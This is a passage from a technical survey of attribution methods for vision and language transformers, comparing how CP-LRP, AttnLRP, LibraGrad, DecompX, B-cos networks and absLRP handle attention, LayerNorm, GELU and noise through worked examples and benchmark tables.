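A vector with two entries is an extreme case because each share is zero. With three entries, $x = (3, 1, 2)$, and the first normalised entry as the output, the output is 1.22 and the shares are 0.61, 0.20 and −0.82. These shares sum to zero, but a heatmap of them would look quite ordinary. In a plain vision transformer, the last LayerNorm comes directly before the class weights, so the total is lost almost at the start of the backward pass. The sum of the shares at the pixels therefore has no fixed relation to the logit.

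GELU also distorts the shares. At an input of −1, it outputs −0.16 but has a slope of about −0.08, so gradient times input gives a share of +0.08 instead of −0.16.

A single attention head shows how these errors combine. Suppose the class token attends to two patches with attention logits (the scaled dot products of its query with their keys) of $\ln 3$ and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the values of the two patches are worth 4 and −2 points per unit of attention, the output is $0.75 \cdot 4 + 0.25 \cdot (-2) = 2.5$.

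Gradient times input assigns 3 and −0.5 to the values, which already add up to the output of 2.5. It also assigns 1.24 to the first attention logit. The query and the key of patch 1 each receive that 1.24 in full, so the head's attributions total 4.97 for an output of 2.5. Ali and colleagues proved, for centred inputs, that the excess is twice the covariance between attention logits and values under the attention weights, which is 1.24 in this head. This covariance will rarely be zero in a trained network, since the attention logits and the values come from the same tokens. The excess also differs from head to head, so some heads are given too much weight in the explanation and others too little.

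### CP-LRP: holding the attention weights fixed

Ali and colleagues' remedy is to detach the quantities that cause the trouble. If the attention weights $p_{ij}$ are constants, an attention head is just a weighted sum of its inputs $x_i$, and the epsilon rule applies with $\varepsilon = 0$:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\, p_{i'j}}\, R(y_j)$$

The value matrix is a separate linear layer and follows the ordinary rule. The LayerNorm rule detaches the denominator, $\sqrt{\eta + \text{Var}[x]}$, which leaves only the subtraction of the mean, a linear operation. For $x = (3, 1)$, the denominator is 1 if we ignore $\eta$, so a function $f = 3y_1 + y_2$ of the LayerNorm output $y$ simplifies to $x_1 - x_2$. The relevance shares of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 3 and −1, which add up to the value of $f$, 2.

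These rules can be implemented without coding them explicitly, by adding a detach call in every attention head and every LayerNorm and then running gradient times input on the modified network. This takes no more computation than an ordinary gradient. Later papers call the method CP-LRP, for "conservative propagation". Researchers had already treated gates as constants in the same way in LSTMs, an older kind of network for sequences.

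The original version used the plain gradient for every other operation, including the activation function in the perceptrons. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks. Newer implementations, such as *HiLRP*, combine CP-LRP's treatment of attention with a separate rule for GELU.

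In the example head, CP-LRP assigns relevances of 3 and −0.5 to the values and zero to the attention logits, for a total of exactly 2.5. Because CP-LRP treats the attention weights as fixed, the product has only one variable factor, so relevance is not double-counted.

But CP-LRP assigns no relevance to the choice of where to attend. If the class token had attended equally to both patches, the output would have been 1. Attending mostly to patch 1 raised it to 2.5, and CP-LRP attributes the whole increase to the contents of the two patches. Suppose the class token attended to the face in patch 1 because of a third patch, showing an animal's ear, whose information had reached it in an earlier block and changed its query. Without the ear, the output would fall from 2.5 to 1, yet the ear receives no relevance from this head for directing the attention. The query and key matrices also receive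 no relevance in any block, so CP-LRP cannot be used to study them.

Ali and colleagues tested the method on text classifiers and on graph transformers applied to molecules and to handwritten digits divided into small regions. The method beat gradient times input, rollout and GenAtt on most tasks. The digit images are quite different from photographs, and Achtibat and colleagues note that the work did not address vision transformers.

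### AttnLRP: sending relevance through the softmax

Achtibat and colleagues wanted the queries and keys to receive relevance as well. They start from the Taylor expansion of each operation around its actual input:

$$f_j(x) = \sum_i J_{ji}\, x_i + \tilde b_j$$

Here $J_{ji}$ is the derivative of output $j$ with respect to input $i$, and the remainder $\tilde b_j$ is whatever the linear terms do not account for. Multiplying through by $R_j / f_j$ splits the relevance $R_j$, so that input $i$ receives $J_{ji}\, x_i R_j / f_j$ and the remainder receives $\tilde b_j R_j / f_j$. What happens to the remainder's share depends on the operation.

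For the product of weights and values, $O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji} V_{ip}$, the sum over patches is linear, so each term $A_{ji}V_{ip}$ receives relevance in proportion to its size. That leaves the division of one term between its two factors. The Taylor expansion offers each factor the full product and leaves a remainder of minus the product. Sharing this remainder equally gives each factor half. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, leads to the same answer. It brings the factors in one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds. Starting from zero, the product stays at zero until both factors are present, so the last to arrive adds everything, and each factor is last in half of the orders. The two steps together give

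$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\, R_{jp}$$

and the same expression summed over $j$ gives the relevance of the values.

The equal split is natural for two factors, but for a longer product it depends on how the factors are grouped. Dividing the relevance of $qkv$ all at once gives each factor a third. Computing $qk$ first and then multiplying by $v$ gives $v$ a half and the other two a quarter each, while computing $kv$ first gives $q$ the half. Ordinary attention applies a softmax between the two products, which fixes the order. Linear attention has no softmax, so a network can multiply in either order and get the same output.

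For the softmax, with outputs $s_j$, the derivative is $s_j(1 - s_j)$ when $i = j$ and $-s_j s_i$ otherwise. Dividing by the output cancels the factor $s_j$. Attention logit $i$ then receives $x_i R_i$ through its own weight, minus $x_i s_i R_j$ for every weight $j$, its own included:

$$R(x_i) = x_i \Big( R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j \Big)$$

The bracket is the relevance of a weight minus the share it would have if relevance were distributed in proportion to the attention weights. It is positive for patches that contributed more than their attention weight alone would suggest.

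Expanding LayerNorm around its actual input would again return almost no relevance, so Achtibat and colleagues expand the normalising step around zero. There, each output depends only on its own input, which receives all of the output's relevance. This is the identity rule, $R(x_i) = R(y_i)$. The subtraction of the mean is linear and follows the epsilon rule. Together, these rules have the same effect as detaching the denominator, so the expansion derives what Ali and colleagues had introduced as a heuristic. The result depends mostly on the choice of zero as the reference point, much as deep Taylor decomposition depends on the choice of root point.

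The identity rule also applies to GELU. GELU acts on one number at a time, so each output's relevance can only go to one input.

In the example head, the equal split sends 1.25 to the values, as $(1.5, -0.25)$, and the same amounts to the attention weights. The softmax rule then gives the first attention logit $\ln 3 \cdot (1.5 - 0.75 \cdot 1.25) = 0.618$. The second logit is 0, so it receives 0. Together, the values and logits hold about 1.87 of the original 2.5, and the softmax's remainder absorbs the other 0.63.

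Each of these shares is exactly half the value from gradient times input, because the softmax rule is equivalent to gradient times input and the equal split at the product halves the result.

AttnLRP does give the ear patch some credit, because half of the 0.618 goes to the query, but the amount is a poor guide to how much the decision mattered. If the attention logits were 10 and 0 instead of $\ln 3$ and 0, the class token would attend almost entirely to patch 1, and the output would be 4, compared with 1 under equal attention. The effect is bigger than before, but the attention logits receive only 0.001. A nearly saturated softmax hardly responds to small changes in its input, so its derivatives are close to zero and the remainder takes almost all of the softmax's share. The values still get their half, so some relevance continues to propagate.

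The loss also varies with the image. If both values were 4, the class token's attention weights would not affect the output, but AttnLRP would still send them half of the output, and the remainder would absorb all of that half. The equal split also halves a contribution's relevance each time it passes through the values in an attention layer. A contribution that takes this path in three blocks keeps an eighth of its relevance, while one that follows only the residual connections is not halved. This probably biases the map towards patches whose information reached the class token in few steps.

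Another difficulty is that adding the same constant to every attention logit changes their relevance, even though the softmax depends only on the differences between them. Adding 1 to both logits in the example leaves the weights and output unchanged, but the relevance of the logits changes from $(0.618, 0)$ to about $(1.18, -0.56)$. Subtracting $\ln 3$ from both instead moves the entire 0.618 from the first patch's logit to the second's. The sum is 0.618 in every case. This can happen in a real network, because a component shared by all the patch tokens adds the same amount to every attention logit of a query. The component doesn't affect where that query attends, but AttnLRP still assigns relevance to it.

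### Should the softmax absorb relevance?

The two methods handle LayerNorm the same way but the softmax differently. According to Achtibat and colleagues, Ali and colleagues hold to strict conservation and argue that the decomposition of a nonlinear function should normally have no bias term. Achtibat and colleagues accept this for products and normalisation, which return zero when their inputs are zero, but not for the softmax, which returns $1/N$ for each of $N$ zero inputs. They conclude that part of every attention weight is present regardless of the attention logits, as a bias would be. They count the relevance absorbed by this part as preserved, as with an ordinary bias, although it belongs to no patch.

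This is a reasonable argument for setting aside $1/N$ of each weight, but the remainder generally differs from $1/N$. With two attention logits of $\ln 3$ and 0, the remainders are 0.54 and 0.46, both close to the $1/N$ value of one half. With logits of 10 and 0, the first remainder is 0.9995. About half of that is the softmax output when all logits are zero, and the rest is the error from approximating a sharply curved function by a straight line. Achtibat and colleagues do state that the bias term contains the approximation error. With the 197 tokens of a plain vision transformer, $1/N$ is only about 0.005, so when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, the remainder for that weight is almost entirely error.

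The alternatives that preserve the total also have problems. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) uses the same Taylor expansion but divides the remainder equally among the inputs. Other early LRP variants, including the LRP pass in Transformer Attribution, apply the identity rule to the softmax as if each weight depended only on its own attention logit. One can also drop the remainder and rescale the linear terms so that they sum to the full amount. The table applies each treatment to the example head, and its last four rows use the equal split at the product.

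| Treatment of the softmax | Values | Attention logits | Total | Attention logits after adding 1 to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (3, −0.5) | (1.24, 0) | 3.74 | (2.36, −1.13) |
| CP-LRP: weights held fixed | (3, −0.5) | (0, 0) | 2.5 | (0, 0) |
| AttnLRP: remainder absorbs its part | (1.5, −0.25) | (0.62, 0) | 1.87 | (1.18, −0.56) |
| Remainder divided equally | (1.5, −0.25) | (0.93, 0.32) | 2.5 | (1.50, −0.25) |
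| Identity rule | (1.5, −0.25) | (1.5, −0.25) | 2.5 | (1.5, −0.25) |
| Remainder left out | (1.5, −0.25) | (1.25, 0) | 2.5 | (2.39, −1.14) |

Equal division and the identity rule both assign relevance to the second attention logit, which is zero. This causes a problem in the next step, because an attention logit is a sum of products of query and key entries, and products such as 2 and −2 can sum to zero. Dividing a relevance of 0.32 in proportion to these two products, with a stabiliser of $10^{-6}$, produces shares of about 630,000 and −630,000. Achtibat and colleagues observed the same effect in LLaMa 2-7b, a language model. Relevance stayed between −4 and 4 under AttnLRP and CP-LRP, but under equal division and the identity rule it grew to around $10^{15}$ in both directions, and the heatmaps looked like random noise. AttnLRP's rule multiplies by the attention logit itself, so a logit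 of zero receives no relevance.

Leaving the remainder out can reverse the sign of a relevance value. Raising the first attention logit draws attention away from the second patch, which was lowering the score. AttnLRP therefore gives the first logit a relevance of +0.21, but after the rescaling this becomes −0.25.

So the realistic choice is between CP-LRP and AttnLRP. CP-LRP conserves total relevance but assigns none to the computation of the attention weights. AttnLRP assigns some relevance to that computation, but the total shrinks.

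### What the choice changes in practice

Relevance lost at the softmax can add up over twelve or more blocks. In one ablation, *HiLRP* reports that 0.29 of the relevance remained under AttnLRP's Taylor rule and 0.82 under CP-LRP, but it does not name the network. These figures do not match the paper's detailed ablation on Swin-B, where the relevance sum differed from the logit by about 2% under both rules. The Swin-B ablation probably measured the sum close to the output, since elsewhere the paper gives a conservation ratio of only 0.77 at Swin-B's input.

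The plain ViT-B is a more likely source. There the pixel relevance differed from the logit by 85% on average under the Taylor rule and by 39% under CP-LRP. Retained fractions of 0.29 and 0.82 would suggest errors of 71% and 18%. Both sets of figures can still be right, because overshoots and undershoots on different images cancel in an average ratio but not in an average error. The fractions 0.29 and 0.82 are safer to treat as a sign of the direction and rough size of the effect than as properties of a particular model. The shortfall under CP-LRP must arise outside the attention product, which conserves relevance exactly under that rule. Biases and the step from patches to pixels are the obvious candidates.

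On ViT-B, CP-LRP kept more of the total than the Taylor rule but was worse at finding the object. The highest point of the map fell on the object in 70% of images under CP-LRP and 90% under the Taylor rule, while a random point would do so in 61%. *HiLRP* still uses CP-LRP by default, on the grounds that the Taylor rule produces a map with enhanced contrast and not a decomposition of the logit. This reasoning holds if the aim is a decomposition. In the paper's wider benchmark, which method scored higher depended on the model. AttnLRP did better on ViT-B (0.78 against 0.70), while HiLRP, using CP-LRP, did better on DeiT-B (0.90 against 0.84).

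Language models provide the strongest evidence for AttnLRP. Achtibat and colleagues measured how often the most relevant token in a text fell inside the correct answer to a question about that text. For Flan-T5-XL, which has standard attention layers, the rates were 94% for AttnLRP and 91% for CP-LRP, while for Mixtral 8x7b they were 96% and 50%. Mixtral uses an additional softmax to route each token through a few of several expert sub-networks, and its perceptrons contain extra products. Handling these operations carefully can therefore improve attribution more in Mixtral than in a plain vision transformer.

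Evidence from BERT, an older and simpler language model, favours CP-LRP. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares relevance with the change in output when one token is removed, and CP-LRP matched this change better than AttnLRP. Holding the attention weights fixed helped most in the middle and late layers. This is a little surprising, because removing a token also changes where the remaining tokens attend, and only AttnLRP assigns relevance to that. Perhaps the softmax rule adds more error than information, which would fit its dependence on an arbitrary offset and the near-zero relevance it assigns in confident heads.

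For standard vision transformers, the practical difference seems small. The two methods score almost the same in Achtibat and colleagues' deletion tests once both use the gamma rule in the linear layers. Achtibat and colleagues themselves recommend bypassing the softmax, as CP-LRP does, in these models when speed matters, and add that this also reduces the noise the softmax layer introduces into the gradient.

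## Treating the network as a linear map fixed by its input

CP-LRP holds the attention weights and the LayerNorm denominators at the values they took for one image. If we do the same for GELU, no nonlinear operation remains. GELU multiplies its input $z$ by a gate $\Phi(z)$, a number between 0 and 1 that grows with $z$, and with the gate fixed this is multiplication by a constant. Everything else in the network is a matrix multiplication, an addition or the subtraction of a mean. The layers then collapse into a single matrix, and each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus the contributions of the biases:

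$$f(x) = w(x)^\top x + \sum_i c_i(x)\, b_i$$

The weights $w(x)$ and $c_i(x)$ change from image to image, but the formula is exact for the given image. The $b_i$ include the class token and the position embeddings, because these are learned and are the same for every image.

In the attention head from the previous section, two patches contributed 3 and −0.5. If a perceptron unit adds a bias of −0.5 to the head's output and applies GELU, its input to GELU is 2, its gate is 0.977 and its output is 1.95. With the gate frozen, the patches' shares are 2.93 and −0.49 and the bias's share is −0.49, which add up to 1.95. The ordinary gradient uses GELU's slope of 1.085 instead of the gate, so the shares total 2.17.

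### Why this is LRP

Gradient times input equals the epsilon rule on a linear network, and the frozen network is linear apart from its biases. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* proves the equivalence one operation at a time. In each linear layer, the activations cancel as in the earlier derivation for linear networks, giving the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$. At a frozen GELU whose output has gradient $g$, the input's relevance is $z \cdot \Phi(z) \cdot g$. This equals the output times its gradient, so relevance passes through unchanged, as under the identity rule. At the attention product, all relevance goes to the values because the attention weights are detached. Gradient times input on the frozen network therefore gives the same attribution map as CP-LRP with the epsilon rule in the linear layers and the identity rule for GELU.

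The equivalence holds with or without biases. The denominator in the epsilon rule includes the bias, so both procedures leave out the same share of relevance when assigning it to the inputs. But the pixel relevances add up to the logit only if all biases are zero or if we add their shares back. Setting the biases to zero is therefore a useful check on an implementation.

The activation function must also return zero for an input of zero, as GELU and SiLU do. A sigmoid returns 0.5 for that input, so it cannot be written as the input multiplied by a gate.

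The gradient version does not divide in the linear layers, so it needs no stabiliser. It also extends to rules that do not correspond to a frozen network. For example, detaching half of each attention product and leaving the softmax unchanged gives AttnLRP. This implementation ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

### LibraGrad

Mehri and colleagues arrive at nearly the same network from a requirement they call FullGrad-completeness. A function meets it if its output equals the gradient times the input, plus the gradient times the bias for every bias inside it:

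$$f(x) = \sum_j x_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} + \sum_i b_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_i}$$

Convolutional networks with ReLU meet this requirement, which may be why gradient methods worked reasonably well on them. Adding or chaining complete functions gives another complete function, so it is enough to repair a transformer one operation at a time. LibraGrad does this by changing only the backward pass:

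| Operation | Change to the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Attention | The softmax weights are constants, so gradient reaches only the values |
| GELU and SiLU | The gate is a constant |
| LayerNorm | The denominator is a constant |
| Self-gating | Each branch receives half of its usual gradient |

Self-gating, which some newer transformers use in their perceptrons, sends a token through two parallel branches and multiplies the results. Both branches are complete once any gates inside them are treated as constants, so both can receive relevance. Any two fractions that add up to 1 would preserve the total relevance, and giving each branch half treats them equally. This equal split gives the average of two frozen networks, each holding a different branch fixed. The softmax is not complete, so the same proof does not cover splitting relevance between the attention weights and the values.

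Mehri and colleagues removed these changes one at a time on EVA2-S, which uses self-gating, and compared the resulting maps with object outlines. With all the changes in place, average precision, a measure of how well the map separates object from background, was 79.4. It fell to between 71 and 73 when the change to attention, LayerNorm or self-gating was removed, but only to 79.3 when the change to activation gates was removed. They suggest that this is because the gates are mostly saturated, and the gate and the slope nearly coincide when a gate is saturated.

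### What a sum over layers means

LibraGrad can be combined with any gradient method. Mehri and colleagues recommend FullGrad+, which computes gradient times input at the input $x_l$ of every layer and adds up the maps, along with a map for each bias:

$$\sum_l x_l \odot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_l} + \sum_i b_i \odot \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_i}$$

In a frozen network without biases, each layer's map sums to the logit, so the maps of $L$ layers together sum to $L$ times the logit. With biases, the total is not a simple multiple of the logit, because each map omits the biases that enter after it. The completeness proof applies to FullGrad, which uses the first layer's map and the biases, but not to FullGrad+.

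Dividing by $L$ would correct the scale, but the average would still show where the evidence was located during the computation rather than which pixels it came from. Suppose a logit of 2 comes entirely from the pixels of patch 1, so the first map is $(2, 0)$. If attention then moves three quarters of that evidence into patch 2's token, the second map is $(0.5, 1.5)$ and the average is $(1.25, 0.75)$. Patch 2 receives more than a third of the credit, although its pixels contributed nothing. The average is close to a decomposition over the image only if each token mostly holds evidence from its own patch. The heatmap also omits evidence that has already reached the class token, so the last layers count for less.

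The summed maps do match objects better. These are the average precisions over seven large or recent models, on which random maps scored 38.3:

| | Ordinary gradients | LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 39.9 | 54.8 |
| FullGrad+ | 43.4 | 67.9 |

Nearly half of the improvement from 39.9 to 67.9 comes from summing over layers, after which the map no longer decomposes the logit. Summing may help because the maps of different layers contain different noise, which partly cancels. FullGrad+ seems a good choice for finding the important region, but its values should not be read as contributions to the logit.

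### DecompX: the same map computed forward

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, compute the decomposition during the forward pass. They write each token $x_i$ in each layer as a sum of vectors, one for every token $k$ of the original input:

$$x_i^\ell = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k}^\ell$$

Each of these vectors passes through the layer separately. Attention mixes them using the weights computed in the forward pass, LayerNorm divides them by the same standard deviation, and the activation function multiplies them by the ratio of its output to its input. At the end, the classification layer turns the class token's vectors into one number per source token for each class.

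Rollout also tracks how tokens mix, but it reduces each connection to a single weight. That weight cannot show whether a long vector is perpendicular to the direction that matters for "cat", or whether two vectors cancel. DecompX keeps the vectors themselves up to the logit. Modarressi and colleagues tested it on BERT by masking the words that each method rated most important in film-review sentences. Accuracy fell to 40.8% when DecompX chose the words and to 57.7% when ALTI did, the best rollout-based method in the comparison. They tested only English text classifiers and left vision to future work.

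DecompX can also divide the biases among the tokens, so that the whole logit is attributed to the input. Each token's share of a bias is proportional to the absolute dot product of the bias with that token's vector. In the example unit, the contributions of 3 and −0.5 divide the bias of −0.5 in a ratio of 6 to 1, and the final shares become 2.51 and −0.56. They add up to 1.95, but patch 1's share is now 0.42 lower because of a constant that does not depend on the image. Omitting the biases made little difference to the masking results, though it gave special tokens such as separators too much weight.

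DecompX and the backward methods multiply the same chain of matrices from opposite ends. A backward pass starts with one logit and carries one gradient vector per token. DecompX starts with all the source tokens and carries a vector for each of them at every position. For a Base model with 197 tokens, DecompX carries about 30 million numbers per layer, compared with 150,000 for a backward pass, and its computation is also greater by a factor of roughly the number of tokens. A backward pass takes a small multiple of the computation of one forward pass, however many tokens there are.

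The backward method is clearly preferable for a single heatmap, but it needs a separate pass for each output. DecompX is more competitive when someone needs many outputs, because one pass decomposes all 1,000 ImageNet logits, as well as every token in every layer.

Results on images fit the view that the two directions compute the same thing. Mehri and colleagues ran DecompX without biases on their seven models, and on six of them its average precision was within about one point of LibraGrad's gradient times input. On the seventh, EVA2-S, DecompX scored 60.0 and LibraGrad 72.1, perhaps because the original DecompX has no rule for self-gating. Their version of CP-LRP averaged only 45.5 over the seven models. It must have treated some operation differently, since identical rules would have produced identical maps.

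### B-cos transformers: training the map to be readable

An exact linear map can still look like noise. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2023), in *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, note that this is the usual result for ReLU networks, where the frozen map gives gradient times input. They therefore change the network, replacing most linear units with B-cos units:

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat w^\top x \cdot |\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1}$$

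where $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1. With $B = 1$ this is an ordinary linear unit. With $B = 2$, a unit with weights $(1, 0)$ responds to the input $(3, 4)$ with $3 \cdot 0.6 = 1.8$. A unit with weights $(0.6, 0.8)$, which point in the same direction as the input, responds with 5, the largest output possible for that input. To produce a high logit, training has to turn the weights towards patterns that occur in images of the class. The combined weights $w(x)$ then come to resemble the object, and they can be displayed as a colour picture.

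For a given image, the cosine factor is a constant, so it can be held fixed, like a gate. The units have no biases. Attention needs few changes because it is linear once its weights are fixed. This first design replaces the position embeddings with a learned table of how strongly each position attends to every other, which multiplies the attention weights.

Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, trained complete B-cos transformers on ImageNet. They went back to position embeddings, so part of each logit again comes from constants rather than the image. To test the maps, they arranged four images of different classes in a grid and measured what share of the positive relevance for a class fell on the correct image (25% by chance).

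| B-cos model | Accuracy (%) | Difference from ordinary model (points) | Positive relevance on correct image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 60.0 | −10.3 | 69.8 |
| Small | 69.2 | −5.2 | 72.1 |
| Base | 74.4 | −0.9 | 74.6 |
| Base with four convolutional layers in front | 77.1 | +0.3 | 86.5 |

Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one, scored about 42% on the ordinary Base model. The loss of accuracy is large for small models and almost disappears for larger ones. Böhle and colleagues suggest that the convolutional layers help by giving the first attention layers more meaningful features to compare, which makes them less likely to mix patches that merely look alike.

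The bigger drawback is retraining. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) reduce it by starting from an existing network. They rewrite the network as a B-cos network with $B = 1$ and biases, then raise $B$ to 2, remove the biases and fine-tune. A Small vision transformer converted this way reached the same accuracy as a B-cos model trained from scratch, and did so 9 times as fast. The procedure also worked on CLIP, a large model that matches images with text. The result is still a new network with different weights, so its maps do not explain the old network's decisions. This may rule the approach out for a classifier already in use.

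More recently, *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026) reported grid-test scores of 79.7% for a B-cos transformer and 87.7% for one with convolutional layers in front, compared with 58.4% for AttnLRP, the best existing method on an ordinary Base model. But for the share of attribution inside the object's bounding box, the B-cos models scored 69.4% and 75.6%, below the 80.8% of Transformer Attribution on the ordinary model. B-cos maps seem to be better at telling classes apart than at avoiding the background, although a comparison between different networks can't settle this.

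### What freezing leaves out

Just as CP-LRP gives the image no credit for determining the attention weights, a frozen map gives it none for the denominators and gates. Wróbel and colleagues express the omission as a formula. If a layer computes $F(X) = L(X)X + B$, where $L(X)$ is its frozen map, then its derivative has two parts:

$$D_X F = L(X) + \big(D_X L(X)(\cdot)\big)X$$

The second part describes how the map changes with the input. For the GELU unit above, the two parts are 0.977 and 0.108. Wróbel and colleagues discard the second part because it can fluctuate strongly under tiny changes to the image, and because they want to explain the prediction rather than its sensitivity. The instability is a good practical reason, but the other reason is less convincing, since how the image produced these attention weights is also part of how the network reached its prediction.

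The omission can cause a large error. In the example head, patch 1 has a share of 3 in an output of 2.5, so the frozen map predicts that removing it would lower the output by 3, to −0.5. In the real network, removing patch 1 makes the softmax give all of its weight to patch 2, and the output drops by 4.5, to −2.

In an extreme case, the values of 4 and −2 could come entirely from position embeddings, with the image controlling only where the class token attends. The image would then determine the output, yet every pixel would receive zero relevance from this head. The decomposition would still be exact, but it would assign the whole output to constants. Real networks are unlikely to be this extreme, but the conservation total would not reveal it if they were. The same applies to B-cos transformers, whose attention weights also depend on the image.

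How much this matters in practice appears to depend on the model. *A Close Look* compares CP-LRP with AttnLRP on sentences where a language model must choose a singular or plural verb. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the verb's subject was among the two most relevant tokens.

| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 69 | 78 |
| GPT-2 small | 74 | 71 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 69 | 88 |

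The ordering was the same for the larger model tested in each family. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* does not explain why the families differ, which is a little troubling because their components are so similar. The BERT result also conflicts with the leave-one-out comparison in the previous section, where CP-LRP did better, so the ordering depends on the test even for a single model.

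## Noise, position and the step from patches to pixels

A relevance map can sum to the logit and still be unreadable. For a logit of 8, the map may contain tens of thousands of positive and negative pixel relevances that sum to 8 but are scattered like static over the whole image. Gradient times input and the epsilon rule often produce such maps on vision transformers.

### Where the noise comes from

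In deep networks, the gradient can differ sharply between two nearly identical inputs, an effect known as gradient shattering. This can happen even where the output is stable. For example, suppose a layer with a single input computes $F(x) = L(x)\,x$, where $L(x) = 1 + 0.01\sin(100x)$. Near $x = 2$, the output stays within about 0.02 of $x$, but the derivative, $L(x) + x\cos(100x)$, ranges from about −1 to 3. Gradient times input can therefore change from about −2 to 6 when $x$ moves by only 0.03. Freezing $L(x)$, as CP-LRP and LibraGrad do with attention weights, keeps gradient times input at about 2.

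Freezing does not help with cancellation inside the linear layers. Under the epsilon rule, a unit with a relevance of 1 and input contributions of 100 and −99 passes a relevance of 100 to one input and −99 to the other. If the two inputs lead back to different pixels, these amounts don't cancel, and both show up in the heatmap.

The last step, from patch tokens to pixels, adds a pattern of its own. If $g$ is the frozen gradient at a patch token and $E$ is the patch embedding matrix, colour value $p$ in that patch receives

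$$R_p = x_p \sum_d E_{pd}\, g_d$$

Each column of $E$ is a fixed pattern of 16 × 16 × 3 weights, and every patch uses the same columns. The weights inside each patch are therefore a mixture of the same patterns, and the mixture changes abruptly at the patch border, which produces a grid with a spacing of 16 pixels. Wróbel and colleagues trace the grid partly to attention. They observe that such patterns are fairly stable across images and so give little information about any particular image.

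Summing the relevance within each patch removes the fine pattern but leaves a map of 14 × 14 blocks. Explanations of language models normally stop at this level, because a reader wants one score per word, not one per entry of the word's vector. This is probably partly why they look cleaner.

### What the gamma rule does

The usual remedy is the gamma rule, which enlarges positive weights before dividing the relevance. With $\gamma = 0.25$ and positive activations, the contributions of 100 and −99 become 125 and −99, and the shares are 4.81 and −3.81. The shares still sum to 1, but their absolute values sum to 8.6 instead of 199. For a unit with positive activations and a positive output, the sum of absolute values cannot exceed $(2 + \gamma)/\gamma$, which is 9 here, however closely the contributions cancel. The epsilon rule has no comparable limit when $\varepsilon$ is negligible.

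The limit does not hold for units with negative outputs, which are common in transformers. For example, contributions of 80 and −100 become 100 and −100, and the rule then divides by almost zero. The generalised gamma rule from the background section avoids this by enlarging the contributions that have the same sign as the output.

Achtibat and colleagues use the gamma rule in the linear layers of vision transformers but keep the epsilon rule in language models, where they found no visible noise. On images, adding the gamma rule to CP-LRP raised its score in their deletion test from 2.53 to 6.06.

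The rule dampens real counter-evidence along with the noise. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) calls the preference for positive evidence disproportionate. Losing counter-evidence matters little for locating the object, but more for explaining why the network was unsure.

Theory does not determine the value of $\gamma$ either. *HiLRP* sets it to 0.25 for most layers and reports that conservation on Swin and PVT holds at every setting, while localization depends on $\gamma$ on every network. It suggests choosing a value for each layer subject to conservation, but that condition cannot narrow the choice where every value conserves the total. The alternative is to tune $\gamma$ on a deletion or localization test, but a good score on that test is then no longer independent evidence for the map. Achtibat and colleagues list the need for tuning as a limitation of their method.

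Some relevance is also lost on the way to the pixels. *HiLRP* reports that pixel relevance sums to between one sixth and four fifths of the logit, depending on the network, and attributes this to the gamma rule in the patch embedding and early convolutions. This explanation seems incomplete, since the gamma rule itself conserves relevance except for what goes to biases and the stabiliser.

### absLRP: dividing by the size of the output

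Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, take a different approach to cancellation. Their rule, absLRP, passes on only positive contributions, as the z-plus rule does, but divides them by the absolute value of the unit's output:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(x_i w_{ij})^+}{\left|\sum_k x_k w_{kj}\right| + \varepsilon}\, R_j$$

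They motivate it with a small network. Two inputs, both equal to 1, feed the hidden units $h_1 = 2x_1 - x_2$ and $h_2 = -5x_1 + 6x_2$. Both hidden units equal 1, and the output is their sum, 2. The z-plus rule gives the two inputs equal relevance. Vukadin and colleagues object that the contributions to $h_2$ are much larger, with absolute values summing to 11 against 3 for $h_1$, so the input that drives $h_2$ should count for more. The table starts each rule with a relevance of 2:

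| Rule | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, with ε near 0 | −3 | 5 | 2 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | −0.33 | 2.33 | 2 |
| Z-plus | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| absLRP | 2 | 6 | 8 |

absLRP does rank the second input first, which the z-plus rule fails to do. But this network simplifies to $-3x_1 + 5x_2$, so the first input lowered the output, and absLRP gives it positive relevance. The total is also four times the output. The objection to the z-plus rule is fair, but the gamma rule meets it here without losing the sign or the total.

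absLRP makes its maps class-specific by starting with a relevance of 1 for the target class and $-1/N$ for each other class, where $N$ is the number of classes. Evidence that supports all classes equally then largely cancels. Negative values in the map come from evidence for other classes, since the rule never passes on a negative contribution. The starting values sum to only $1/N$, or 0.001 on ImageNet, so the map would not decompose the logit even if the rule conserved relevance.

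In a transformer, absLRP treats the LayerNorm mean and variance and the softmax denominator as constants. It runs separate passes for the queries, keys and values and adds the results. Without an equal split like AttnLRP's, this counts the relevance of a product more than once.

Vukadin and colleagues tested the rule on two convolutional networks, VGG and ResNet-50, and on the Base vision transformer, using images from ImageNet and PascalVOC. They report that it clearly outperforms existing methods and describe its maps as sparse and free of noise.

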